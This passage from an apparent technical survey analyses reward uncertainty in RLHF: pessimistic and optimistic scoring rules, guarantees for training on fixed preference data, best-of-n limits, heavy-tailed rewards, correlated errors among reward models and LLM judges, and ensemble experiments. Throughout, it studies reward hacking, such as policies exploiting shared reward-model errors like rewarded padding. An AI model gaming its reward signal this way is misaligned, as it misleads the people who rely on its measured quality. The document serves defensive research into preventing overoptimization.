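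The mean does not reflect disagreement among the ensemble's members, while the other two rules are forms of pessimism. Both pessimistic rules need scores with a common zero point, as does any measure of an ensemble's spread. The mean can be used without one, because the members' offsets average to one constant per prompt.

### One formula from an imaginary adversary

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single expression. Each model starts with an equal weight of 1/K. An adversary wants to make the weighted average score as low as possible and may move weight towards the low-scoring models, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old. With new weights q_i and scores r_i, the adversary minimizes

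Σ q_i r_i + β Σ q_i log(K q_i).

At the minimum, moving a little weight from one model to another cannot lower the total. This means that r_i + β log(K q_i) has the same value for every model. Call that value c. Solving for the weights gives

q_i = (1/K) exp((c − r_i)/β).

The weights must add up to 1, which fixes c:

c = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the models. The adversary's total is the weighted average of r_i + β log(K q_i), and every term equals c, so the total is c as well. Hahami and colleagues use this number as the reward. In finance its name is the entropic risk measure. The same formula works for a Bayesian posterior, with E as the average over the posterior.

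When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move any weight, and the formula gives the mean. When β approaches zero, moving weight costs nothing, so all of it goes to the lowest score and the formula gives the worst case. For values in between, one can expand the formula in powers of 1/β:

c = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when a few scores are unusually low. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The variance-penalized rule is then exact, with λ = 1/(2β).

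Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, which leaves no separate λ to tune. They acknowledge that the two play different roles and need not be equal. This matters in practice because a KL penalty of 0.1 would make λ equal to 5, so a response whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 would lose five points. They also suggest that a tuned λ may work partly because it compensates for badly calibrated variances, which a λ fixed by theory can't do.

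### Five models, two responses

Suppose five reward models all score response A at about 2.0, while response B gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1. B wins on the mean, 3.0 to 2.0, and A wins on the worst case. The variance of B's scores is 4 (dividing by five), so the variance-penalized rule prefers B as long as λ is below 0.25. A's reward is 2.0 under every rule because the models agree. For B, the exact formula and the variance shortcut with λ = 1/(2β) give:

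| β | Adversary's weight on the dissenting model | Exact reward for B | Variance shortcut for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | −0.68 | −7.00 |

Under the exact formula, the choice flips from B to A at a β of about 2.6. With a β of 0.2, the shortcut gives B a reward six points below −1, the lowest score from any model. This happens because the shortcut treats the scores as normally distributed with mean 3 and variance 4, which adds a long lower tail that an adversary can exploit when β is small. Adding the next term of the expansion doesn't reliably help. With κ₃ equal to −12, the extra term corrects the shortcut from 2.80 to 2.78 when β is 10, but when β is 1 it moves the shortcut from 1.00 to −1.00, further from the exact value of 0.58.

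Five scores also give only a rough estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores from K models, the estimate's relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71 percent for five models and 47 percent for ten. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 201 models. With so few scores, the convention for computing the variance matters too. Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1 rather than K, as is usual for samples, which raises B's variance to 5 and lowers the shortcut at β = 0.2 from −7 to −9.5.

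The exact formula, by contrast, comes out too high on average because it can't account for a low reward that a sixth model might have given. This bias grows as β shrinks relative to the spread. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance shortcut for small ensembles because five scores give even poorer estimates of κ₃ and the later terms. That seems reasonable when β is large compared with the spread, but the shortcut can fail badly otherwise, as it does for response B. No version of the formula lowers the reward of a response that all five models overrate equally.

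### Why the sign is an assumption

The same paper derives a second formula in which uncertainty raises the reward. It treats policy training as a problem of inference. Imagine a yes-or-no event, "this response is optimal", with probability exp(r/β), where the rewards are shifted so that the highest possible one is zero. If r is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average E[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, multiplies the probability of each response by that average. Ordinary training with a KL penalty leads to a policy that multiplies it by exp(reward/β) instead. The two match if the reward is

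β log E[exp(r/β)],

which is never below the mean. With β = 1, response B now gets 3.78, compared with 0.58 from the pessimistic formula. A developer who simply wanted the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, would use the mean of 3.0. All three numbers come from the same five scores, so the scores can't determine which one is right.

Both formulas are older than their use in language models. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, studied

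τ log E[exp(X/τ)],

the guaranteed payoff that an agent with an exponential utility function values as highly as the uncertain payoff X. A negative τ makes the agent averse to risk and gives the pessimistic formula, and a positive τ makes it seek risk and gives the optimistic one. O'Donoghue chose the positive sign and proved that the agent's total loss from imperfect choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

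That proof concerns an agent that can try an action and observe its true reward. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes the mechanism in a simple choice problem, where the optimistic value leads the agent to pick the uncertain option more often, which resolves the uncertainty. Training against a frozen reward model has no such correction, because the model gives an overrated response the same inflated score every time the policy writes it.

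Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, make the sign an explicit setting. They fit the reward function r by minimizing

preference loss − sign × α × J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest value that any policy could reach if r were correct, after the KL penalty, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. They choose +1 when the developer can collect new preferences during training, and −1 when the data are fixed. The positive sign favours reward functions under which some policy would do very well, so the policy goes and tests them. The negative sign penalizes the same reward functions. Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for both settings, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents the same rule.

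Many pipelines fall between the two settings because they collect labels in rounds. They could use optimistic reward estimates to choose which responses to label, and pessimistic estimates as the training rewards until the next round.

### Guarantees for fixed preference data

The guarantees for pessimism all depend on coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses that a policy writes. A common measure, the coverage coefficient, is calculated by squaring the policy's probability of writing each possible response to a prompt, dividing by that response's share of the data, and adding up the results. Suppose a good policy writes each of two responses half the time, and these make up 10 and 40 percent of the data. Its coefficient is 0.25/0.1 + 0.25/0.4 ≈ 3.1. For a policy that always writes a response making up 0.1 percent of the data, the coefficient is 1,000.

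Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that plain DPO has guarantees only if the coefficient is small for every possible policy, including ones that nobody wants. With pessimism, the coefficient needs to be small only for the policy that the developer hopes to match.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved such a result for rewards that are a weighted sum of a known embedding's entries, as in the Bayesian linear head. Their method keeps every set of weights that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, values each policy by the lowest reward that any of these sets gives it, and picks the policy with the highest value. This amounts to subtracting a multiple of the standard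 deviation of each policy's estimated reward, not its variance, from that estimate.

With high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times √(d/n) times a coverage term, where d is the number of entries in the embedding and n is the number of comparisons. For coverage, the comparisons must provide information about what distinguishes the best policy's typical responses from a common reference response, but they don't need to provide any about bad responses. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

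Without pessimism, more data may not help. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which the policy that trusts the best-fitting rewards falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This kind of failure can arise when a response appears in only one comparison. If it wins, its best-fitting score is the highest allowed, and thousands of further comparisons among other responses don't correct it.

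For neural networks, the set of all well-fitting reward functions is too complicated to search. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a way around this. Their adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst compared with a baseline, and pays for it through a poorer fit to the comparisons. Under certain conditions, the order of the two choices doesn't matter, so one can first work out the best policy for each reward function. With a KL penalty, that policy has a known formula. Substituting it leaves a loss with two parts:

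DPO loss + ηβ × average of −log π(baseline response),

where η sets how much the adversary's objective counts relative to the fit. If the baseline responses are the preferred ones in the dataset, the second part is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating them. Developers had already been adding such a loss to DPO, and this result gives a reason why it could limit overoptimization.

An example from the paper has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data point is a comparison in which a beat b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of b is zero, so a policy that writes a half the time and c half the time minimizes it. The supervised loss raises the probability of a to 1.

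The guarantee for this method requires that the comparisons determine how much better the target policy's responses are than the baseline's. The bound on the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But its constants are very large because one factor is (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. With a range of 5 points and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is more than 40 points before including the terms for coverage and model complexity. The bounds in the other guarantees for learning from comparisons also grow exponentially with the reward range. These guarantees show what data a pessimistic method needs, but a developer can't use them to predict how well a particular policy will do.

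Barla and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' guarantee fails when the developer doesn't know the distribution that produced the responses. In UltraFeedback, for example, some responses came from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. The objection seems too strict, since the supervised loss needs only samples of the preferred responses, which the dataset contains. Their criticism of Cen and colleagues is stronger, because the bound for fixed data includes a term for how well the data cover the policy that training produces, and nobody can ensure good coverage in advance.

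Barla and colleagues' own method is the closest of these to the worst-case rule for ensembles. It trains several policies with DPO on separate parts of the data, then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns it, after a correction for each prompt. The guarantee requires only that the data cover the target policy, and it holds without knowledge of where the responses came from. But the proof treats prompts and responses as finite lists of unrelated entries, and it requires about 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ) policies for |X| prompts, |A| responses and a failure rate of δ. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses and a 5 percent failure rate, that is 51 policies, although two or three sufficed in their experiments. Because each policy learns from separate data, the theory does not apply to ensembles whose members share a training set and differ only in their random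 seeds.

### Best-of-n and rare responses

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the case where the reward model is already fixed. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on responses from the starting policy, and C the coverage coefficient of a better policy, with the starting policy in place of the data. If rewards run from 0 to 1, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about C/n + ε√n, leaving out constants and a logarithm. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the terms are:

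| n | Too few good candidates (C/n) | Reward errors (ε√n) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 150 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the candidates include a good response, but also that the reward model badly overrates one of them. Huang and colleagues prove that for large n the shortfall does grow with √n in some cases, so the growth is not just the result of a loose bound. They also prove that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable, since in the hardest cases every method that relies on the same reward model falls short by at least ε√C/4.

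Best-of-n comes close to this limit only under the stricter condition that no response the better policy writes is much rarer under the starting policy. Otherwise, its shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε, even with the ideal n. When ε is 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046.

One alternative to a KL penalty is to penalize the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the starting policy, which is half the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 5, nearly every response scores 0, and one response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores 5. A KL penalty with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of that response by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, which raises its probability to 69 percent. A χ² penalty with the same β multiplies its probability by 11, to 0.11 percent. The multiplier grows exponentially with the reward under the KL penalty but only linearly under the χ² penalty,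 so a single inflated score can do far less damage under χ².

Theorists disagree about whether the theory supports the ordinary KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to use penalties that keep the policy near its starting point. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the best possible guarantee, no matter how strong the penalty is. The χ² penalty does achieve it, and more samples never push the result below the guaranteed level. The developer still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

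Huang and colleagues tested their pessimistic method against best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the starting policy, while their method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n was slightly ahead, at 13.1 percent against 12.4 percent. They suspect that the two methods often perform similarly because answers in these tests are simply right or wrong, in which case the stricter coverage condition adds no further requirement.

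The χ² penalty and the supervised loss assume that the reward model is least reliable where responses are rare, instead of computing an uncertainty for each response. This avoids the extra computation of an ensemble, but it also penalizes rare responses that the reward model scores accurately.

### What pessimism gives up

Under the guarantees, the trained policy is nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well. The guarantees don't extend to better responses outside that coverage, which pessimistic training tends to avoid. In the example with three responses, if the true reward of response c were 2 instead of 0, the data would be the same, since c never appeared in a comparison, and the supervised loss would still steer the policy to response a. In the χ² example, if the score of 5 is correct, the average reward is about 3.4 with the KL penalty and less than 0.01 with the χ²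 penalty.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* shows that allowing for noise in the reward estimates can make training less likely to leave a policy worse than it started. In a simulated choice between three responses, the worst response had by far the noisiest estimate. A policy that ignored the noise ended up worse than the starting policy in 39 percent of 1,000 trials, compared with 0.15 percent for a policy that allowed for it. The paper proves that, if the errors are independent and normally distributed, allowing for the noise never increases the chance of this happening. It also notes that the policy that ignores the noise may get a higher reward when the estimates happen to be accurate.

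If the five models in the earlier example are calibrated, meaning that they are a fair sample of the plausible rewards, B is worth 3.0 on average, and choosing A gives up a point on average. Picking the response with the highest mean is the best choice even among thousands of candidates, because a correct posterior already accounts for the luck behind high scores. The case for pessimism therefore depends on doubts about the ensemble's calibration, or on a developer who would accept a lower average to avoid the worst outcomes. With fixed data, the policy also never recovers the lost point, because nobody labels the responses it has learned to avoid.

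## The theory of errors that all reward models share

No rule for combining scores can correct an error that every reward model makes equally, so how much an ensemble helps depends on how much of the models' error is shared. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out this relationship for the plain average of the scores.

### Shared error and separate error

Suppose J reward models score a response on a common scale. Model j gives it the score

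r_j = q + e_j,

where q is the true quality of the response and e_j is the model's error. Over the responses that the policy might write, each error averages zero and has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The formulas below assume that the models' scores share a zero point for each prompt.

The ensemble's score is q + ē, where ē is the average of the J errors. To get the variance of ē, add up the J variances, each equal to σ², and the J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ², then divide by J²:

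Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The disagreement D is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The true quality q raises every score equally and cancels, so D is the average of e_j² minus ē². Its expected value is σ² − Var(ē), which simplifies to

E[D] = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

A policy trained on the average score can earn more reward by raising q or by raising ē, so Var(ē) measures how much error it can exploit. The disagreement includes only the rest of σ². If five models otherwise agree but all give an extra point for padding, a padded answer's average score rises by one point and the disagreement stays at zero. If only one of them rewards padding, the average rises by 0.2 and the disagreement by 0.16.

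With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.65, the formulas give:

| Models | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.5 |

The last column is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of models with independent errors whose average would have the same variance. With ρ = 0.65, five models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and fifteen more add about 0.1. This value of ρ comes from Afrin and Shihab's rough fit to two real reward models.

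A developer can't tell from disagreement which situation they are in. Five models with independent errors of variance 0.35 also have an expected disagreement of 0.28, so a penalty based on disagreement would treat them the same as the ensemble above. But the variance of their average error is 0.07, about a tenth of the other ensemble's 0.72.

### How far the best of K responses is overrated

Best-of-n selection favours responses with a high ē as well as those with a high q. Let K be the number of responses, and assume that the errors are light-tailed in the sense that

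E[exp(λē)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ.

For normally distributed errors, v is just Var(ē). The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials, so for any positive λ

E[largest ē] ≤ (1/λ) log(K exp(λ²v/2)) = (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[largest ē] ≤ √(2v log K).

The selected response can't be more overrated than the most overrated of the K responses, so the same limit applies to how much it is overrated on average. Its quality falls short of the best response's by, on average, at most twice that limit.

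For K = 32 and σ = 1, the bound is 2.23 for five correlated models and 1.18 for five independent ones. The last two columns below give the actual averages when true quality is also normal, with variance 1, and independent of the errors:

| Ensemble | v | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| Five, ρ = 0.65 | 0.72 | 2.23 | 1.14 | 0.49 |
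| Twenty, ρ = 0.65 | 0.67 | 2.15 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Making five models independent would help far more than adding fifteen correlated ones. In the ensembles shown, the bound on overstatement is two or three times the actual overstatement. The bound on lost quality is even looser. For the five correlated models, it is 4.47, while the actual loss is 0.49.

The bound also covers a search that uses earlier scores to decide which responses to try next, as long as the errors still average zero and stay light-tailed given everything the search has found. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can break this condition, because it moves the policy towards responses that the reward models score wrongly.

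### Heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues noted that selecting for higher scores still raises true quality when the errors are normal and independent of true quality. That result depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

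The construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by more than 1, with a divergence of only about 0.013 nats. If the policy instead writes responses scoring above a million, one time in a million, the average still rises by more than 1, and the divergence drops to about 0.00003 nats. With normally distributed rewards, the divergence grows as the threshold rises. Scoring above 10 standard deviations one time in ten requires a divergence of 5 nats, and achieving the same gain with a higher threshold requires more.

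If errors cause the extreme rewards, a policy can gain arbitrarily high reward while its quality hardly changes and its KL penalty stays small. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Averaging an ensemble doesn't remove the problem. With five models, it cuts one model's extreme error to a fifth, but the remaining error is still heavy-tailed. The models would at least disagree widely in that case, unless they share the error.

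Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence to raise the reward by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

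This is puzzling because Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Under those conditions, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured shouldn't happen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. They describe a case in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but are larger for mediocre responses, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops helping.

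A small change to that case reproduces overoptimization. Suppose quality is normal with variance 1, and the reward model is exact except on responses with quality between −2 and −1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Responses scoring above 2 then have an average quality of about 1.6. The average falls to 0.5 for scores above 3 and to −1.0 for scores above 4, where almost all the scores are errors on bad responses. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a heavy tail, and averaging an ensemble has no effect on it if every model makes the same errors.

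A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can hide real differences between very good responses. Another option is to penalize the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight than KL on responses whose probability has risen sharply. At order 2 it is the logarithm of one plus the usual χ² divergence, so it is closely related to the χ² penalty that Huang and colleagues analysed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on this divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The paper shows that best-of-n is safer than a KL limit here as well, because best-of-n cannot make any response more than n times as likely as before.

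Zhang and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off. Part of this difference may arise because the Rényi penalties were stronger, not better shaped, since the researchers used the same coefficient throughout and the Rényi divergence of a given policy never falls as the order rises.

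### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A developer who wanted to correct for shared error would first have to measure it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone can't provide this measurement. Take any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidates. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

r_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h).

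The errors still average zero and every score is unchanged, so any statistic of the scores, including the disagreement, is unchanged too. But the shared error is different, so we can't tell from the data whether h belongs to the quality or to the error.

For example, suppose a policy writes plain and padded answers equally often, and every model gives 4 to a plain answer and 6 to a padded one. Three accounts fit these scores equally well:

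| Account | Plain: quality and shared error | Padded: quality and shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Padding helps | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Padding makes no difference | 5 and −1 | 5 and +1 |
| Padding hurts | 6 and −2 | 4 and +2 |

A developer can't tell from agreement among reward models whether they are all right or all share the same error, and a hundred more models that gave the same scores wouldn't help. The developer also needs either an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or an answer key, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

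### Checking against two anchors

Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor. Most anchors have errors of their own. If an anchor gives q + η, where η is independent noise with variance τ², the ensemble's average error appears to be ē − η, which has variance Var(ē) + τ². The noise changes every model's apparent error by the same amount, so it looks exactly like shared error. In the example with five correlated models, an anchor with a noise variance of 0.5 would raise the estimate of Var(ē) from 0.72 to 1.22 and leave the disagreement at 0.28.

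Their remedy uses two anchors, with errors η₁ and η₂, and multiplies the two apparent errors instead of squaring one:

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂.

The last three terms average to zero if each anchor's error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the other anchor's error and with the ensemble's error. The average of the product is then Var(ē). In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the anchor's noise variance went from 0 to 1, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at 0.62.

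These assumptions are hard to meet with language models. The estimate is too high if the two anchors share errors with each other, and too low if even one anchor shares the ensemble's flaw. Of the 0.72 in the example, 0.65 is shared error and 0.07 is separate error left after averaging. If one anchor makes the same shared error, the product averages 0.07, so the estimate no longer includes the shared error.

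Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate reward model. When they compared two reward models from different families as anchors, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where their rankings of the responses tended to conflict.

### An audit on school mathematics

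Afrin and Shihab's main audit used 320 grade-school math problems and five reward models from three families. Three of the five reward models were versions of one model. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible ensembles of the reward models on the same answers. They used 120 problems for fitting, 80 for certification and 120 for the final test. An answer's quality was 1 if it exactly matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

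Averaging the five models' scores reduced overstatement of the selected answer's score by 0.107 compared with the average single model (95 percent interval 0.080 to 0.139). Accuracy rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8).

No other method of combining the five reward models was reliably better than the plain average at selecting answers. At K = 32, the average selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and a weighting based on the error covariance each got 13, a method that models hidden causes of shared error got 11, and the best single model got 9. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 problems, so perfect selection would have scored 44. But the small model that generated the answers was correct only 3 percent of the time, and differences of one to three problems can't establish a ranking of the methods.

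The audit also computed a certified limit on overstatement that does not assume normal errors. The calculation adds a correction for sample size to the estimated error variance, then converts the sum into a limit that holds with a stated probability. With one pair of answers to each of 80 problems, the correction was 0.61, while the median variance estimate was 0.017. The certified limit on lost quality was therefore 1, the whole scale, in all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and K. Reducing the correction to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

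One of the two anchors was the answer key, which has no error by definition and was therefore enough to measure the variance without the other anchor. The two-anchor correction has thus passed a test only in simulation. It is needed most on open-ended tasks, where good anchors are hardest to find.

### Correlated errors across model families

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, though most measurements of this come from language models that answer questions or judge responses, not from trained reward models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often.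 So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

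Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
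| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models, the three above and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three models from one company. Combining strong and weak judges gave the most independent errors, since the average correlation between a leading model and an open one was 0.07. But the three most accurate judges still gave the best majority vote, so a higher effective number of judges doesn't guarantee better decisions.

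Wrong reference labels could explain some of this, because they make all the judges appear wrong together, but the effect seems small. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random, which raised the correlation among ten open-weight judges only from 0.21 to 0.23. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5 percent of items with suspect answers changed the average error per item by only about 5 percent.

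There is less evidence on reward models themselves. In an earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab, four models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, but the audit measured errors against another reward model, whose noise would make the errors look more correlated. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten open reward models score every possible single-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The rankings differed substantially, even between models from the same developer, yet the models shared biases, such as overrating frequent tokens. Disagreement between reward models therefore doesn't rule out shared errors.

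An average correlation also doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. Every pairwise correlation is then zero, but all three might be wrong together on a quarter of cases or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general. It also reports that 67 models from 21 families all failed on 5.2 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The estimate rests on 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Joint failures matter most for a policy in training, because disagreement between the reward models can't reveal that the reward is wrong.

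## Training experiments with a simulated human judge

How much error a set of reward models shares has to be found by experiment, so researchers have tested ensembles by training policies against them. Most of these experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model replaces the human judge.

An ensemble can help in two ways. Averaging cancels some of the errors that its members make separately, and a pessimistic rule penalizes responses on which they disagree. Only the penalty uses an estimate of uncertainty, so it matters which one produced a gain.

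### The first ensemble experiment

Coste and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small open language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences labeled one as preferred. In a second version of the data, the team flipped 25 percent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

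In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the average single proxy's by up to about 30 percent without label noise and up to about 75 percent with it. Under noise, optimizing the mean of the five scores still led to overoptimization, while using the worst-case and variance-penalized rules did not. The team found overoptimization hard to produce in best-of-n without label noise, so the noiseless runs are a weak test of whether pessimistic scoring prevents it.

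These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which are easier to read: how often the ensemble's final answer gets a higher gold score than a single proxy's, with 50 percent meaning no improvement. With noisy labels, the win rates were:

| Method and proxy size | Mean | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
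| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n, averaging alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement for the smallest proxies and nearly all of it for the others. In PPO, it accounted for less than a tenth of the improvement for the smallest proxies and about half for the largest. The PPO figures vary by three or four points depending on which single proxy the ensemble is compared with, but the penalty contributes more than that.

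In the 44-million-parameter row, the mean's win rate is almost the same as the penalized rule's, which seems to conflict with the finding that the mean overoptimized under noise. Either the decline in score was small or it came from a few very bad answers, which lower an average score more than a win rate.

The penalty probably matters more in PPO because best-of-n chooses among responses from a fixed policy, whereas PPO can keep shifting the policy towards responses that one faulty proxy overrates. Consistent with this explanation, when labels were noisy, the variance between the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO on their mean, but only by about 20 percent with a variance penalty.

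Pessimism reduced overoptimization in PPO but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. The ensembles also stayed stable when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

The PPO plots run to a KL divergence of 150, which overstates how far the policies moved. Coste and colleagues estimate the divergence by averaging half the squared log-ratio between the new and old policies, which is accurate only for small changes. If they applied the formula to whole responses, as the paper presents it, an estimate of 150 means the true divergence is at most √300 ≈ 17 nats.

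Ensembles of four or five proxies did better than ensembles of three, and results changed little over a range of penalty weights. Performance on held-out data predicted robustness poorly. In best-of-n without label noise, the single proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Yang and colleagues tested a penalty without averaging, using a single reward model with a Laplace-LoRA uncertainty estimate. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy and the gold model that Coste and colleagues used, with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each score, and tried several multiples.

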